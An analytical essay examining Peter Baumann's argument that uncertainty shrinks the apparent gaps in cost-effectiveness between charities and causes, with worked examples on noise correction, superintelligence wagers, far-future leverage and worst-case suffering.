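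Jeff Kaufman replied with the case of two people in unremarkable jobs who give to GiveWell's top charities, one $100,000 a year and the other $1,000. Weiler agreed that the larger donor has 100 times the impact, other things being equal. Within two weeks she had revised the essay to grant that for some decisions the difference an action makes probably follows a power law. She still held that uncertainty flattens the distribution of expected impact, perhaps enough that in many cases it is no longer a power law.

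Kaufman's case refutes a claim about people, but it does not settle the dispute about charities, because both donors support the same charities and achieve the same amount per dollar. One simply has more money. Sharing out credit does not settle the dispute either, because a donor needs to know what would change if the money went elsewhere. Weiler herself accepts that shares of credit are irrelevant to whether giving $100,000 is better than giving $1,000.

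### Correcting for noise

Errors also produce the optimizer's curse that Baumann mentions. According to Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019), Smith and Winkler first described the curse formally in 2006, and called the gap between an option's expected and realised value "postdecision surprise". Suppose ten programmes all do 100 units of good, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20. No estimate is biased, but the highest of the ten will average about 131, so a donor who picks that programme should expect it to do about 31 units less good than estimated.

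The Bayesian adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) corrects for this. If the error and the prior belief about the true value are both normally distributed,

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

where w = V / (V + N), V is the variance of the true values, and N is the variance of the error. The website BeerAdvocate does something similar when it treats every beer as if it already had ten average reviews, so that a few perfect scores cannot carry an obscure beer to the top.

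Because cost-effectiveness is closer to log-normal than normal, the formula works better on logarithms. Suppose A's estimate is 1,000 times B's, a gap of three orders of magnitude, and noise accounts for half the observed variance in the logarithms. Then w is one half, the gap shrinks to 1.5 orders of magnitude, and A is about 32 times better (10^1.5). The factor is about 500 if noise accounts for a tenth of the variance, and between 5 and 6 if it accounts for three-quarters. This assumes that the two estimates are equally noisy. If A's is noisier, it should shrink further.

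V is hard to choose because the true spread of effectiveness is what is in dispute. GiveWell doubts that anyone can make the adjustment by explicit calculation in most real cases. The form of the prior also matters. With a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate X whose error is as large as X itself, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the more extravagant a claim is, the less it counts. Ord agreed with adjusting estimates but objected in the comments that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for such cases.

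If B is a typical programme, shrinkage narrows the gap by lowering A, whereas Baumann's heuristic raises B. The result of shrinkage also depends far more on the size of the original gap. When half the variance is noise, a gap of 10^30 shrinks only to 10^15. Noise would have to make up about 97% of the variance to reduce the gap to a factor of ten, as a 10% credence does in Baumann's calculation.

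Baumann's mechanism can also be expressed on a log scale. If B's impact is log-normal with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, its expected value is about 14 times its median. If A's impact is known exactly, a thousandfold gap between the medians then shrinks to a gap of about 70 between the expected values. If A's impact is equally uncertain, its expected value rises by the same factor and the gap stays at 1,000. In this model, uncertainty narrows the gap only when B's impact is more uncertain than A's.

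### From health programmes to whole causes

Comparisons within global health have the great advantage that every programme's benefit can be counted in the same unit, and a few comparisons between fields share it. In Todd's figures, the average health programme in poor countries does about 25 times as much good for the money as the average public health programme in Britain, and even the best 2.5% of the British programmes fall short of the poor-country average. Each average covers a hundred programmes or more, so independent errors should partly cancel, though averaging would not remove any general upward bias in DCP2's estimates. Among programmes with positive returns in the American data, education programmes do about four times as well on average as criminal justice programmes.

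These gaps concern direct benefits. Tomasik thinks the full difference between health charities in rich and poor countries is smaller, because people in rich countries have more influence on the world economy, on culture and probably on advanced AI. He is unsure whether that influence is good, and still prefers charities in poor countries.

Todd believes that causes often differ by a hundredfold or a thousandfold, even after corrections for error, because comparing them adds another large source of variation. That is a reasonable argument for a wider spread of estimates, but some of the added variation is disagreement about how to compare the benefits. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Dickens's post, estimated that the Shrimp Welfare Project had been 64,300 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. He also reported that using another organisation's figures for the intensity of pain,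 and a guess of his own, would make his estimate about 1,300 times lower, which would leave the project about 49 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. A single judgment about how bad pain is accounts for three of the nearly five orders of magnitude, and no trial of a health programme could settle it.

The collections also leave out most research and political advocacy, which Todd thinks include some of the best opportunities, and many hopeless projects that nobody thought worth a trial. So the true spread could be wider than the measured one. But a wider spread among projects that nobody can measure is of limited use to donors, who have to identify the good ones beforehand. The data are even less useful for judging work on the far future, since none of the measured results depends on whether 10^40 people will one day exist.

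## What follows for AI, the far future and research into priorities

Baumann applies his heuristic to whole scenarios as well as to charities. Some people argue that altruists should assume that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is coming, even if they think it unlikely, because their work could matter vastly more if it does. Baumann sees some merit in this argument but doubts that the impact differs by several orders of magnitude. He thinks decisions in a world without superintelligence might have similarly large effects, and that even a small chance of this reduces the expected difference in impact.

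### Betting on superintelligence

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving. Someone can prepare for it and help 10^12 beings if it comes, or prepare for a world without it and help 10^6 beings if it doesn't. The first option helps an expected 0.1 × 10^12, or 100 billion, beings, and the second helps an expected 0.9 × 10^6, or 900,000. On these figures, the person should prepare for superintelligence even though it will probably never arrive.

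Now add a 10% credence that preparing for a world without superintelligence would also help 10^12 beings there. Its expected impact becomes

0.9 × (0.1 × 10^12 + 0.9 × 10^6) ≈ 90 billion

which is nearly as much as 100 billion. The table divides the expected impact of preparing for superintelligence by that of the alternative.

| Probability of superintelligence | Original stakes | With a 10% credence in equal stakes | Stakes certainly equal |
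|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 110,000 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 65% | 1.9 million | 19 | 1.9 |

With the added credence, the two options are equally good when the probability of superintelligence is about 9%. This agrees with Baumann's advice on wagers. He thinks a tenfold difference in expected impact is enough to justify acting as if the higher-impact hypothesis is true, provided both hypotheses have a credence of more than about 10%. His heuristic therefore still supports a moderate wager, but it reverses the choice when the probability is 1%.

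At a probability of 65%, or any other above 50%, preparing for superintelligence is the better choice even if the stakes are equal, so justifying it doesn't require a wager.

The calculation values work for a world without superintelligence at a tenth of 10^12, but that value is right only if the work is the kind that would have the huge effect. If the effect depends on an opportunity that nobody has identified, a person who prepares for that world will probably miss it. Someone who wants to use Baumann's argument to choose a project therefore has to explain how the project could plausibly have that effect.

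Many people who expect AI to dominate the future concentrate on scenarios in which it advances suddenly or a single system gains power, because they think the stakes are highest there. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding replies that values could also become locked in during slow growth, when the chance of success may be higher and the risk of accidental harm lower. A person who hopes to influence one dominant system may also have to guess in advance which system that will be. If ten look equally likely and the person can influence only one, that alone divides the expected impact by ten. Laws, institutions and social values, by contrast, could affect many systems at once.

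Baumann (2017) had a similar outlook in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, which appeared less than three weeks before his essay. He leaned towards a gradual takeoff, relatively long timelines, and AI that resembles an economy more than a single agent. This made him mildly sceptical that technical work on controlling AI was the best way to shape it, because industry and governments would have time to do much of that work. He also noted a reason to plan for short timelines, because fewer people would have worked on safety by then and each would matter more. That is also a wager, but a modest one, since if a hundred people work on a problem instead of ten thousand, each might matter a hundred times more, which is far from an astronomical difference.

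### Influence over a very large future

Baumann accepts that future beings will probably vastly outnumber those alive today, and that this is a good reason to care about the long term. But he doubts that our impact on them is many orders of magnitude more important than our impact on the present. A donor needs to know how much one person can change, and the number of future beings measures only what is at stake.

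Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, gives several reasons why that may be little. Later generations can undo most of what people do now, and they will often be better placed to solve their own problems. A large future also dilutes influence. If N people have equal shares of control over how all N lives go, each person controls

N × 1/N = 1

life's worth, whether N is a thousand or 10^40. Baumann writes that this arguably cancels the astronomical stakes exactly, unless people today are in an exceptional position. He gives one reason to think they are. In a large future almost everyone lives later, and people can influence their successors but not their predecessors. On this simple model, the advantage of far-future work is as large as the present is exceptional. If people alive now have a million times an equal share of control, the advantage is roughly a factor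 of a million.

The leverage penalty builds the same idea into a person's starting credences by making the prior chance of being able to help N people proportional to 1/N. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who named the penalty, pointed out that it can make a prior too small for any evidence to overcome. Tomasik describes this drawback in his simulation essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. If a "Matrix Lord" from outside our universe opened a fiery portal in the sky and offered to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) for five dollars, someone who applies the penalty still could not be persuaded that the offer was real.

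The penalty is easier to overcome for smaller claims. If k is 1,000, the prior chance of being able to help a billion people is one in a million, and evidence that is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false brings the odds to about even. In *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*, Baumann (2020) therefore treats the penalty as a rule about priors that still allows wagers backed by strong evidence.

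Tomasik's simulation argument has a similar effect without a penalty. In his model, F is the share of later sentience that goes into simulations of planets at Earth's present stage. If a civilisation eventually creates 10^30 times as much sentience as Earth has now, and F is one in a million, there are 10^24 simulated Earths for every real one. Far-future work then has 10^30 times as much at stake, but only a 10^-24 chance of happening where there is a far future to influence. The product is 10^6. If the future is ten billion times larger still, the stakes rise to 10^40, the chance falls to 10^-34, and the product is still 10^6. Tomasik's other factors, T and D, raise this to his estimate of ten million.

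So once F is well above zero, larger estimates of the future's size do not strengthen the case for far-future work. The case depends instead on F, and Tomasik bases his figure for it on guesses. He assumes a 0.05% chance that civilisations devote 20% of their sentience to simulating ancestors, with 1% of those simulations covering the right period.

Tomasik considers the objection that simulations might last as long as real civilisations. The present stage would then make up a tiny part of each simulation, perhaps 10^-20, F would be close to zero, and the far future would regain its enormous lead. He finds this unlikely, because computer processes and companies are mostly short-lived and he expects the same of simulations. Another objection is that nearly all civilisations may die out before they can run many simulations, but then the far future is probably small too, which also weakens the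 argument for giving it priority.

### If the present is exceptional

The dilution argument is much weaker if events in this century fix the course of civilisation permanently. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a permanent world government or the division of resources in space could lock in values, institutions and the distribution of power. Anyone who finds that likely has a reason to reject Baumann's doubts about the far future.

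Yet the paper also supports smaller gaps among long-term projects. It disputes Maxipok, a principle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which tells altruists to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The paper divides the impact of an action x, compared with doing nothing useful, into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

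Here P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and b marks the baseline. The left-hand term is the gain from raising the chance of survival, and the right-hand term is the gain from improving the future if humanity survives.

In the paper's example, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% worse. If the future is otherwise worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 and the worse future subtracts 5, so the world government does net harm even though it is the better choice under maxipok.

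The principle would be safer if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or close to one very high value, since only the odds between them would then matter. The paper argues against this picture on the grounds of moral and empirical uncertainty, with reasoning close to Baumann's. Someone might be 80% sure that only survival matters but give 20% to the view that better institutions would do as much good. That person should value work on institutions about a fifth as much as work on survival. However, this argument only narrows the gap between long-term projects, and doesn't help compare either of them with malaria nets.

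### The value of research into priorities

Baumann concludes that if causes differ less than people thought, finding the best one should matter less. A larger share of altruistic work is then worth doing, and practical considerations, such as what a person is good at, should decide more cases. In his own field, s-risks, he thinks relatively few people can work productively because the research is abstract and spans many disciplines, so those who can may have a comparative advantage. Weiler gives much the same advice in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, suggesting that people choosing a job ask which contributions their community lacks and which of those they are well placed to make.

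But Baumann thinks the argument has limited force, because a factor of ten is still enormous in practice. Someone with ten years to improve the world could spend eight of them looking for an intervention ten times as good as their current one. The two remaining years would achieve 2 × 10 = 20 units of good, against 10 × 1 = 10 without the search. A search that finds a tenfold improvement is worthwhile if it takes less than nine years.

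The example assumes that the search succeeds. If it succeeds with probability r and the person otherwise returns to the original work, the expected result is 2 × (10r + 1 − r), which exceeds 10 only if r is above 44%. If the best intervention were a thousand times as good, a chance of 0.4% would be enough. Smaller gaps therefore weaken the case for long-shot research the most, though the example leaves out the value of one person's findings in guiding many others.

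Research can reopen small gaps in expected impact, which is a further reason not to infer too much from them. Suppose A will certainly help a billion beings, while B has a 1% chance of helping 100 billion and otherwise helps a thousand. Each has an expected impact of about a billion. If a study reveals which case is true, a donor can choose B when it is better and A the rest of the time, for an expected impact of 1.99 billion. The study nearly doubles the donor's expected impact because so much was uncertain beforehand. In Baumann's original example, B never does better than A, so the same study would not help the donor.

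According to *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, Paul Christiano argued for research into priorities on the grounds that causes differ greatly in impact and that people should not yet be confident in their top causes. Baumann's heuristic weakens the first premise but supports the second.

### Worst cases and later wagers

Baumann returned to the heuristic in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, which considers whether people who want to reduce future suffering should concentrate on the very worst futures. He proposes ways to measure how far these futures dominate. They could be said to dominate if the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of expected suffering. Another measure is the Gini coefficient, commonly used for income inequality, which is 0 if every outcome contributes equally and approaches 1 if a single outcome accounts for nearly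 all expected suffering. Baumann suggests a threshold of about 0.75, and notes that estimates for global income lie between 0.61 and 0.68.

He finds it plausible that future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. Its distribution would then be log-normal, with a Gini coefficient of

G = erf(σ/2)

where erf is the error function and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of suffering. G is 0.52 if σ is 1 and 0.84 if σ is 2. The two measures can disagree. When σ is 2, the Gini coefficient is well above Baumann's threshold, but the worst 1% of outcomes account for only about 37% of expected suffering. They reach half when σ is about 2.3, at which point one standard deviation is a factor of ten.

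The answer also depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes differ in the size of the multiverse, or in whether we live in a simulation, the distribution may be extremely unequal just because nobody knows the answers to these questions. Baumann prefers to compare possible states of civilisation, such as more or less cooperative ones, and to assign each the suffering that people today would expect from it. This averages over the open questions, as in his 2017 essay. He is not convinced that the resulting figures span more than about six orders of magnitude.

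Baumann is less sure here about the effect of uncertainty than he is in the essay. He writes that doubts about one's whole model of the future could leave room for Pascalian wagers or could smooth out the expected values, and that the overall effect "seems unclear". He recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes, because the worst cases may be the hardest to prevent.

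His overview of wagers, dated January 31, 2020, is similarly moderate. It collects hypotheses that, if true, would let people do unusually much to reduce suffering, because the world is large, the future will be bad, or the future is easy to influence. One is that transformative AI will arrive soon, which might offer an exceptional chance to shape what follows. Some of the wagers conflict. For example, suffering reducers have more to prevent if future groups refuse to compromise, but more influence if those groups are willing to. Baumann advises moderate updates and warns people who act on a wager not to start believing that the hypothesis is true.

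He also mentions an alternative to expected values for partly moral questions, such as whether insects or small digital minds matter. In a "moral parliament", each moral view has influence in proportion to a person's credence in it, so a view with 10% credence gets about a tenth of the influence, however high its stakes. This prevents a view with astronomical stakes from dominating the decision, but it also means that a 10% credence no longer raises B almost to the level of A.

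By 2020 Baumann endorsed only moderate versions of the arguments for focusing on the long term and on worst cases. He applied the heuristic to his own cause, s-risks, and considered further work on them valuable, but "not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work".

### Uncertainty without a ratio

The essay has drawn few direct replies. The main objection on record is Daniel's, which Baumann reports himself. Weiler's list of earlier writers who had questioned huge differences in impact between interventions includes Tomasik but not Baumann.

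Recent work on unawareness, however, supports the rival conclusion that deep uncertainty makes expected impacts imprecise rather than similar. Unawareness is ignorance of possibilities that nobody has thought of, or has thought of only vaguely. On this view, the expected impact of an action is an interval, and no single number within it is the correct one. If the intervals for two actions overlap widely, neither action is better, but they are not equally good either.

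Adding an extra dollar for charity to one of two options settles the choice if the options were exactly equal, but not if they are incomparable. Someone who has no idea whether a campaign for AI regulation will do more good than harm in the very long run would still have no idea after learning that it costs slightly less than expected.

This view challenges Baumann's 10%. He argues that people can't be confident that B falls far short of A, but that doesn't show how likely B is to match A. If every credence from one in a million to 10% is equally defensible, then in his example of a billion beings against a thousand, A's expected impact could be anywhere from 10 to 500,000 times B's. If B might also do enormous harm, the range for its expected impact could include negative values, and there may be no meaningful ratio.

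Defenders of precise estimates can point out that skilled forecasters do better than chance on complicated geopolitical questions without tracing every possible cause. Critics can reply that wars and elections depend on fairly familiar forces, while the long-run effects of superintelligence may depend on mechanisms nobody has yet imagined. Past surprises support this reply. For example, early warnings about the dangers of AI seemed plainly beneficial, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it. These doubts apply much less to the direct effects of malaria nets, because people understand how nets work and have seen the results.

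This challenge weakens Baumann's estimate more than his negative claim. Someone with imprecise credences can agree that nobody should be confident that A is a million times better than B, but deny that "about ten" is the right replacement. Baumann's donor still chooses A unless B has some practical advantage, whereas a donor who finds A and B incomparable has no impartial reason to choose either, and might fall back on personal fit or more immediate goals. That donor also can't assume that more research is the answer, because its long-run effects may be just as hard to judge.
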